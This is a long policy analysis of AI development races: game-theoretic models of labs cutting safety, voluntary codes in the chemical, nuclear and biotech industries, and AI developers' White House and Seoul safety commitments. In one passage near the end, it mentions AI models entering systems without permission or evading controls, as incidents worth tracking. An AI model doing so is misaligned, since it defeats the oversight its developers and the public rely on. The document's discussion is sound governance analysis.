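The limit on enmity also depends on the danger. With two labs, the limit is twice the chance of disaster, so labs that expected cutting corners to bring a 50 percent risk would take care at any enmity up to 1, while labs that put the risk at 2 percent would take care only if e were no more than 0.04. Two labs can therefore care equally about safety and still act differently because they estimate the risk differently. At e = 0.1, a lab that puts the risk at 2 percent expects a payoff of 0.98 if it is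 the only one to cut corners, but only 0.95 if both labs take care.

A similar turning point appears in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study of people playing a repeated race game. In any one round, two unsafe players earn 2 points each and two safe players earn 1 each, so there is no dilemma. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over a whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss. Mutual safety is therefore the better outcome only if the risk exceeds about 13 percent.

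A shared fear of AI may not be enough to stop a race, even if it is well founded. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a case in which the danger persists after a firm stops scaling up its technology. In that case, firms are restrained by how fast the risk grows as they advance, and even a severe risk cannot stop them if it doesn't grow. Firms already in great danger have little future left to protect, so they have less to lose by taking on more risk. Labs therefore need to believe that their own restraint affects the risk, not just that AI is dangerous.

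Researchers disagree about which of the two games the real race resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. The paper disputes that reading, arguing that racing sacrifices safety, may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) covers the same debate about races between states and cites writers who see a trust dilemma, because a race raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of AI.

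The disagreement is mostly about the numbers in the table. Nobody has measured e for an AI company, and estimates of the danger vary enormously. Some companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma while rivals that have less to lose or fear disaster more face only an assurance problem.

### More labs, and labs that are behind

With five equal labs, each wins a fifth of the time when all are careful. Mutual care is then worth 1 − 0.8e to each lab, and the limit on enmity falls from 0.2 to 0.125. Adding more labs lowers the limit only slightly further, and never below 0.1.

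The need for trust grows much faster. At e = 0.1, five labs still have an assurance problem, but a single careless rival is enough to beat a careful lab. If each lab judges its four rivals separately, it must think each of them about 91 percent likely to be careful, compared with 47 percent with one rival. A value that could hold between two labs might easily fail among five that trust each other just as much.

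Labs are also rarely equal. A lab that is sure to lose a careful race gets only 1 − e when both labs are careful, so even with two labs it will cut corners once e exceeds 0.1, half the limit for an equal rival. This fits the experiment with human players, in which falling behind drove people toward unsafe choices. A lagging lab therefore has good reason to break a norm of care that the leader may be content with.

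All these figures assume that winning is worth a great deal. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that coming second has advantages in many industries, since latecomers can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If the same is true of AI, a developer loses less by being beaten, and restraint is easier. The paper describes its analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

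### Why a clear line is easier to hold

In the example, a lab that abandons care has to accept a 10 percent risk of disaster all at once. Real labs can cut precautions a little at a time, by testing for one week less or slightly shrinking the team that looks for flaws. This makes restraint much harder to sustain.

Suppose two equal labs are both at safety level s, so that each can expect s(1 − e/2). If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, it wins for certain and can expect s − ε. The cut pays whenever

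ε < s × e/2.

If e is above zero, a lab can always gain by cutting safety, provided the cut is small enough. The other lab then has the same reason to go slightly lower, and so on. At e = 0.1, labs that can cut safety by a tenth of a percentage point at a time would keep undercutting each other until s fell to about 0.02, a 98 percent chance of disaster. Yet the same labs, with the same values, could both have taken full care if the only alternative had been a 10 percent risk.

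Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result for teams that know each other's capabilities. Let s be the leader's safety level, Δ its capability advantage over the second team, and e the level of enmity between teams. To win, the second team must be less safe than the leader by more than Δ, so its expected payoff is at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if s is at most Δ/e. When the teams are tied, Δ is zero, so their safety falls to zero if there is any enmity.

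This is a worst case, because it assumes that even the smallest cut in precautions decides the race. Skipping a day of testing rarely does, and labs seldom know exactly how evenly matched they are. In the model, two teams with e = 0.1 take every precaution when they know nothing about capabilities (see the first table).

Letting firms adjust over time may also help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while the level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a steady rate. Firms with equal capabilities both pause unless they are too far above that level, in which case they race. One likely reason for this milder result is that each firm can respond if the other speeds up. But if a shared value took hold too late, the firms would already be racing.

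A clear rule can turn a choice of degree back into a choice between two options. A rule like "Test adequately before release" makes it easy for a lab to test a little less each time. But a lab either follows or breaks the rule "Do not release a model until an outside group has finished these tests", and others can often tell which. Askell and colleagues make the related point that when an agreement's terms are vague, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, and the other side doesn't know when to respond.

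A clear rule must also require the right things. If a lab can comply by running the listed tests badly, labs will undercut each other on test quality instead. It also helps if breaking the rule takes a large departure from it. In the example, full care survived at e = 0.1 because the only way to cut corners was very dangerous.

### Trust and the reasons to cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, asked what makes companies more likely to develop AI responsibly when they expect others to do the same. They compared the expected value of cooperating with that of defecting, as in the calculation above, and derived five factors. The first is trust, the probability p. The other four correspond to the rows of the table: companies gain more from mutual care, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by cutting corners alone, and get worse results when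 everyone cuts corners.

Values can affect several of these factors at once. A lab that minds losing less has more to gain when every lab is careful, and less to lose if it is the only careful one. If its staff would resign over cut corners, it has less to gain by cutting them while its competitors are careful. Laws and liability work on the same factors from outside, by penalizing carelessness. Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety.

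They add that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, since any change that would solve the dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not vice versa. Anything that moves companies from the left column of the table to the right therefore makes later agreements easier to reach, even if it doesn't produce restraint by itself.

Trust can also be self-reinforcing, because a company that shows more trust in a rival gives the rival reason to trust it more in return. Distrust spreads in the same way. For this reason, Askell and colleagues warn against treating companies as if they cared only about profit. They use that assumption to study a bad case but do not find it plausible, and they think it can come true if enough people act on it. The warning is convincing for an assurance problem, where expectations decide the outcome, but less convincing for a prisoner's dilemma, where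 a company cuts corners even if it trusts its rival completely.

Their example of a company trying to lower the stakes is OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. In the race model's terms, OpenAI was promising near-zero enmity, but only toward rivals that met this description. Somebody still had to decide which rivals qualified, and a company in a close race has a strong incentive to decide that its competitors don't.

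### Norms that depend on what others do

The race model treats each team's preferences as fixed. Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* explains how a norm can change them. Its first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, defines a social norm by what people believe and prefer. They must know the rule and when it applies. They must also prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Some people also need the possibility of punishment or approval, while others simply find the expectation reasonable.

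Bicchieri contrasts such norms with moral rules, which, like shared values, do not depend on what others do. But she acknowledges that even moral commitments can falter, as they did for many people in concentration camps.

On Bicchieri's account, norms turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game. A purely self-interested player most prefers to cheat a cooperative partner. A norm follower who expects the partner to cooperate prefers to cooperate too, but still dislikes being the only one who cooperates. This is essentially the change from the e = 0.3 column to the e = 0.1 column. (Bicchieri's norm follower also prefers mutual cheating to cheating alone, which the lab at e = 0.1 does not, but both have the same best reply to each move.) The new game has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody cooperates and one in which nobody does. If people stop expecting others to comply, they go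 back to playing the original game.

The example shows how strong such a norm would have to be. Suppose cutting corners lowers a lab's payoff by g, through guilt, lost reputation or angry staff. At e = 0.3, a g of 0.05 is enough to make care the best reply to a careful rival, but g would have to reach 0.135 to make care the best reply to a careless one. A lab whose g lies between these figures behaves like Bicchieri's norm follower, and a lab whose g is above the higher figure behaves as if it held an unconditional value.

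A norm may never reach the higher figure. Bicchieri argues that people feel guilty about breaking a rule only if they think others' expectations that they follow it are legitimate, and that they stop thinking so once they see many people break it. Developers would then feel less guilt about cutting corners just when a careless rival made that guilt most necessary. Some developers' safety frameworks contain this kind of conditional restraint in competitor clauses, which let the developers relax safeguards if rivals do not match them.

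Fear of punishment and the wish to please make people follow a norm only if others can see what they do or notice its effects. Much safety work happens inside companies, where outsiders cannot easily tell a thorough test from a hasty one. Bicchieri conjectures that norms about private conduct may outlive other norms because nobody observes the breaches, but may also decay very quickly once people learn how common the breaches are. On this view, a safety norm could seem widely followed for years and then collapse after one well-publicized leak.

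### What happened in 43 simulated races

The calculations don't show how people who care about AI safety would behave in a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. Each turn they choose policies and divide up their research effort, and they can keep some moves secret. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

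Many players already knew and cared about the subject. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in almost every game at least one team championed safety. But no team chose to delay deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Company teams often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it in their own research.

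Agreements did not reliably solve the problem either. Only a few games produced agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and players often broke them. Games tended to end better when states coordinated effectively, or when players paused development before reaching AGI. The facilitators thought the best chance was to spend years building trust and then sign treaties with rigorous verification.

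This is weak evidence about real companies. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the study, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Players came mostly from Europe and North America and from circles already interested in AI risk. When teams had signed a treaty, the facilitator might secretly ask each of them whether it would comply or try to defect, which suggests defecting to all of them. The game also has a last turn, when players have no future cooperation to lose, and a disaster in the game doesn't harm them in real life.

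Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain tends to be another's loss. That puts its players close to full enmity (e = 1), where the race model already predicts little restraint. The games therefore do not show how rivals with low enmity would act.

The games may reveal more about expectations. Players acted as they thought presidents and company heads would, and well-informed people repeatedly had those leaders race and cheat. Bicchieri's norms require people to believe that others will comply. If real developers expect each other to race and cheat, they lack that belief, even if all of them would prefer mutual restraint.

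### What a value can remove and what it leaves

Values can most directly change the part of enmity that comes from attitudes, such as pride, dislike of a rival, or a conviction that no one else deserves to win. If the heads of two companies came to see a rival's safe success as nearly as good as their own, a prisoner's dilemma between them could become an assurance problem. No contract can change their minds in this way, and without that change the companies would be constantly tempted to cheat on any agreement.

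The rest of a company's enmity comes from money. A developer with decades of data center leases to pay for has reason to fear losing customers to a rival, even if its managers would be glad to see the rival succeed. Agreements to share the winner's gains, which Askell and colleagues mention as one way to ease the problem, would reduce that fear, but they are themselves a form of coordination.

A concern for safety can make a race worse. A lab that cares about safety and thinks its rivals are reckless may conclude that it has to win to keep the technology out of their hands. This can happen even when all the labs sincerely care about safety, because each may be wrong about the others.

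A value held by some labs also cannot make up for its absence in others. In the two-lab example, the chance of disaster is 10 percent whether one lab cuts corners or both do, because a careless lab wins either way. With five labs, the chance is still 10 percent if four are careful and one is not. Emery and Trist's condition that all members of the field must hold the value is therefore very hard to meet in a race, and the value itself provides no way to deal with a newcomer who rejects it.

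Even if every lab holds the value, each still has to believe that the others do. Labs can't directly observe whether a rival is sincere, and a careless lab can make a promise as easily as a careful one. To raise its confidence that a rival is careful from 40 percent to the 47 percent that the example requires, a lab needs evidence of what the rival is doing, which outside checking could supply.

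## What have voluntary codes achieved in other dangerous industries?

Chemical companies, nuclear power companies and molecular biologists have all tried to restrain dangerous work by setting their own standards. Chemical companies mostly checked their own compliance, nuclear companies sent inspectors to one another's plants, and the biologists at first trusted one another to comply.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

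In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every chemical company's reputation suffered, because most of the public did not distinguish one from another. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favorably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Canadian companies responded to the disaster with a program called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted its own version in 1989.

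Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed these practices without setting targets for results. For example, companies had to keep reducing waste, but by no particular amount, so in theory one could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the code, and one board member described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited the penalties that competitors could agree to impose on each other.

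Supporters hoped that meetings, embarrassment and new values would be enough. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested this using data on the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these firms were large and owned about a third of the plants.

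A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill requires an emergency response. One pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit in each year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual emissions and this estimate, and a firm counted as improving if the average score of its plants fell.

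Firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join, as were large and well-known firms. King and Lenox suggest that membership helped hide poor performers, because outsiders could not easily tell them from careful companies. Members improved more slowly than non-members of similar size and type. But when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compared each firm with its own record, the difference was no longer significant. That method could detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The study is therefore better evidence that the program failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm.

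The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, possibly because the program drew critics' attention to them, while members continued at about their old pace. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

### Later studies and outside certification

Dirty firms may have joined because they expected trouble reducing their pollution, in which case the program did not cause their slow progress. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the program's effect from the effect of which firms joined, using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the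 example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, but should not directly change emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana.

With this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year on average, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of progress. The result depends on the plants being independent of each other. For instance, if Dow reacted to the pressure by moving dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the method would count the move as an effect of membership.

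The program seems to have done better on accidents. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, cite research by the same two economists that found fewer accidents at members' plants between 1988 and 2001. The estimated reduction ranges from 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction from 1995 to 2010. They suggest the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or that other companies had caught up.

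Members struggled to keep even the softer promises. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 plants belonging to members and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these were not audits, and when the group repeated the survey in 1998, the results were little better.

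From 2005, members had to obtain certificates from independent auditors. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King was hopeful about this and other changes, citing newer research in which members were more likely to have systems that reduced toxic waste. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the certification requirement and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues also found no effect on accidents.

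A likely reason is that the auditors were certifying management practices. A company could have excellent procedures for setting pollution targets and still set easy ones. Auditors can only enforce what a code requires, and this code never required a particular level of emissions.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards and inspect plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. His title refers to the companies' dependence on one another, since a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against them all.

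In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how its inspections worked. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings. INPO discouraged checklists, and its inspectors watched how people worked and how crews handled simulated emergencies. It matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting.

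Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out a grade for every site, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 percent received a 1. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot, and a plant with a 5 had to shut down. The other executives often offered to lend staff to a struggling plant. At dinner, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with the top grade, and one former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

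Grades also affected what companies paid for insurance. Their mutual insurer could look at the grades and charged less to insure plants with better ones. No company had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and in practice would probably have lost its insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, backed this system. INPO kept its grades from the public but told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported dangerous conditions at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner did not respond adequately to years of peer pressure, and the NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the company proposed a plan for restarting, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several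 top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Afterwards, other companies took INPO's warnings more seriously.

INPO's chief executive told the National Commission that the average reactor's output had risen from 63 percent of the maximum in the 1980s to 91 percent, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010). Emergency automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none at a typical reactor, and workers' radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six. These are large improvements, but every American operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. Regulation had also tightened, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants.

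Rees took values into account. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, he sorted the lessons of the accident into management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience, and professionalism. Professional pride helps explain why a private grade mattered so much to an executive. Inspection made that pride useful by tying it to how well a plant ran, and the regulator dealt with the company that did not respond. INPO still works alongside the NRC and contributed a section to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

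### The pause on recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until the risks were better understood. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that would allow most of the work to resume.

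Of the three cases, this comes closest to a shared value restraining people without enforcement. No inspectors visited laboratories, and no law required anyone to stop. The researchers seem to have complied anyway, and several features of the request made this easier. It came from leading experimenters who were suspending their own work and asking their rivals to do the same. It named particular kinds of experiment, which gave scientists a clear line that is easier to hold in a race. It was also temporary. A scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble benefiting, because publishing the results would have revealed the breach.

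Money probably mattered as well. American biologists depended heavily on federal grants, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation paid for the conference, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Scientists had reason to expect their funders to care who had complied.

The participants voted on safety principles but did not settle how to enforce them. The organizers' draft included a proposal meant mainly for American institutions, but the participants never discussed it and the final statement left it out. In June 1976, 16 months after the conference, the NIH issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow or risk losing funding. A shared concern for safety had restrained scientists long enough for a funder to write rules, but nobody tested whether it could have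 done so for years.

Commercial pressure was also only beginning. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early experiment that alarmed biologists also encouraged entrepreneurs. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research, and today's AI developers pay for theirs.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Four conditions might explain why INPO achieved more than Responsible Care: a shared fate, a small membership, real inspection, and a credible outside threat. The table compares these conditions with those in frontier AI in late 2026.

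| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Shared reputation | Shared reputation and reliance on public permission | Shared fear of accidents and of outside control | Partly shared, but rivals can gain from one another's trouble |
| Membership | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 firms | All 26 operators | A small research community | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
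| Inspection | Self-assessment, later certification of management | Every site, every two years | Almost none during the pause | Mostly by agreement with each developer |
| Outside threat | Possible regulation | Shutdown, and loss of insurance | Loss of grants from 1976 | Possible regulation |

The chemical companies also had a shared fate, and it was clearly not enough. King and Lenox point out that the companies shared a reputation. A fleet that overfishes soon catches less, but a chemical company that pollutes suffers only if people notice. The industry could therefore protect itself by improving its image instead of its plants. AI developers are in a similar position when the public cannot tell a careful company from a careless one.

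Nuclear companies also had less to gain from beating each other. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced economic competition among them, so one company could lend engineers to another without losing customers to it. In the race model's terms, their enmity was close to zero. AI developers compete for customers, staff and investors, and a developer whose rival has to withdraw a model may pick up the rival's business. INPO's friendly inspections may depend more on weak competition than on anything AI companies could copy.

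Frontier AI has the advantage of a smaller group, with fewer leading developers than the 26 nuclear companies and far fewer than the chemical firms. But INPO covered every nuclear operator, and no newcomer could start a reactor without the government's permission. AI developers don't need a comparable license, so a newcomer could stay outside an agreement among today's leaders.

AI developers are also harder to inspect than nuclear companies, which used similar equipment and had little reason to hide it from each other. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that oil companies worry more about exposing proprietary techniques, and AI developers have at least as much to protect. Independent inspectors would reduce that worry, but they would still need detailed access and would have to know what good performance looks like. INPO could count emergency shutdowns and measure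 radiation, but tests for dangerous AI capabilities are becoming less informative as models improve.

It also matters who runs the inspections. People in the oil industry told the National Commission that safety standards written by their trade association increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". The association was also the industry's main lobbyist and regularly opposed rules that would raise costs. The chemical association, too, began as a body to protect its members from harmful regulation. INPO, by contrast, could not lobby for nuclear power. An AI version of INPO would need to keep inspection separate from lobbying.

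AI differs most from nuclear power in the outside threat that companies face. Threats of regulation can get a code started. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of several American trade associations, found them only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought unsafe. But a company can relieve that pressure just by joining. Getting members to follow the code takes a threat aimed at the individual company, such as the NRC's power to close Peach Bottom. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the president in September 2026 has no such threat behind it.

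Banking shows the risk of relying on a voluntary program. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment banks, let the largest of them assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. Its chairman ended the scheme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to them. Like the leading AI developers, these firms were few and sophisticated, and they had strong reasons to avoid ruin.

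### Harms that are harder to see

Bhopal and Three Mile Island were sudden events at known places with known owners. Some harms from AI may involve no single accident to investigate and no obvious company to blame, such as when a model helps thousands of criminals slightly or leads employers to leave jobs unfilled. Executives would then have little reason to fear that one company's failures would hurt the others.

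The chemical industry's record supports this objection. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents, at least at first, while members' pollution got worse relative to that of comparable plants. Outsiders can see an explosion and easily trace it to a plant, but emissions spread out and mix with those of other plants. This difference may not fully explain why the code did better on accidents, because the studies measured the two outcomes in different ways.

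The government required plants to report releases of listed chemicals every year, and researchers used those reports to discover that the program was not working. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. What AI developers do is harder to observe than this pollution was, so a voluntary AI code could fail in the same way without anyone being able to show it.

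Asilomar is the best counterexample. The biologists stopped before any accident happened, because they could imagine one. But they were considering experiments in their own laboratories, so they could prevent the accident by not doing them. AI developers have that option only for models they have not yet released.

INPO also judged plant safety by tracking small failures, such as unplanned shutdowns, that were common enough to count and might lead to something worse. AI developers could do the same with cases in which models enter systems without permission or evade controls. These cases are among the more visible problems with AI, and each can be traced to a developer, so a shared code is more likely to work for them than for job losses or crime. The code would provide little protection against a disaster that wasn't preceded by smaller failures, or one so large that the industry had no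 chance to learn from it.

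## What have AI developers promised, and how much have they kept?

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have made two main sets of safety promises, one to the White House and one at an international summit in Seoul. Neither came with inspectors or penalties, so both are more like the chemical industry's early code than like INPO. Researchers have since tried to assess how well the companies kept these promises.

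### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had sought. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. No Chinese company signed, nor did Elon Musk's xAI.

In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies agreed to:

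- have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to look for dangerous abilities and flaws, which is called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and with each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model
- reward outsiders who report problems
- help users recognize AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
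- give priority to research on risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

These promises are narrower than they sound. In the July version, the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. In the September version, they covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies also meant the promises to lapse once regulation covered the same issues. Most importantly, none of the eight promises commits a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing.

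### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The second set of commitments dealt with that gap. On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu. Four more companies joined later: Nvidia, the American startup Magic, and China's 01.AI and MiniMax.

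In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, each company agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to check whether its models had crossed them, and to explain beforehand what it would do if they had. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold. The text doesn't make this depend on what rivals do, so on paper each company promised to hold back even if its rivals didn't.

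Each company promised to publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If its approach changed afterwards, it would say so publicly and explain why.

Three Chinese developers made the same promise as their Western rivals, but Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, never signed it. None of the three had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Chinese companies a little credit for signing other safety pledges, though one reviewer dismissed these as generic. Chinese developers must also follow national rules, whether or not they make voluntary promises.

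Companies have continued to sign new commitments. Six agreed to the White House accord of September 2026. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined the Paris Call for AI Safety, promising mechanisms for shutting AI systems down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power. In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted ten principles for responsible development after a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). It is too early to judge compliance with any of these agreements. But when Mistral joined the Paris Call, it had apparently still not published the framework it had promised in Seoul.

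### How a safety framework works

The frameworks are the main product of the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, draws on aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries to describe what a framework should contain. The company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses one measure of how dangerous a model is and another of how well its safeguards work, and sets how effective the safeguards must be at a given level of danger. If the safeguards can't meet that requirement, the company pauses.

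OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follows this pattern fairly closely. The company published version 2 in April 2025, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their frameworks, lists no later version as of September 2026.

One danger it covers is help with biological weapons. OpenAI classes a model as "High" if it could give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. A "Critical" model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention.

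To check whether a model has reached one of these thresholds, OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it can run cheaply on many versions of the model. If the results are worrying, specialists look more closely. The most direct test would be an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt the relevant tasks with the model's help and others without it. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship models the institute assessed in 2026.

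A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, block harmful answers, ban users, and guard the weights against theft. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards while it is still in development.

An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead. OpenAI's leaders make the decision and can overrule the group, a power the Future of Life Institute has urged the company to remove. The framework also has a competitor clause, which applies if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

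The order of these steps is clear, but the threshold that triggers them is less so. People can honestly disagree about how much help to a novice is meaningful, and a company in a close race has a reason to raise the threshold a little each time. Meta's 2025 framework was more concrete about cyberattacks. One outcome it described was a fully automated break-in to a large corporate network with up-to-date software and multi-factor login. An outside tester could build such a network and check whether the model can break into it.

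### What it means to keep a promise

Suppose a fishing company promises to land no more than 500 tons of fish this year. If it lands 480, it has technically kept its promise. But if it also landed 480 last year, the promise may not have changed anything. And even if the promise led the company to cut its catch from 700 tons, the fish stock may keep shrinking because other boats take what it left.

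Similarly, a study could find that AI developers kept all their promises without showing that the promises changed their conduct or made the field steadier. The available studies mostly examine whether developers did what they literally promised.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published the most thorough check on the White House commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 judgments.

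A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. The other ten ranged from IBM at 53 percent down to Apple at 13. (Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.)

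The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Each scored at least 60 percent, and they averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The forum may have helped, since it publishes guidance on such commitments. But its members include the biggest developers, which can afford more staff to write safety documents, and all six were among the first seven companies to sign. The seventh, Inflection, did not belong to the forum and scored 37 percent, though a single company is weak evidence that membership made the difference.

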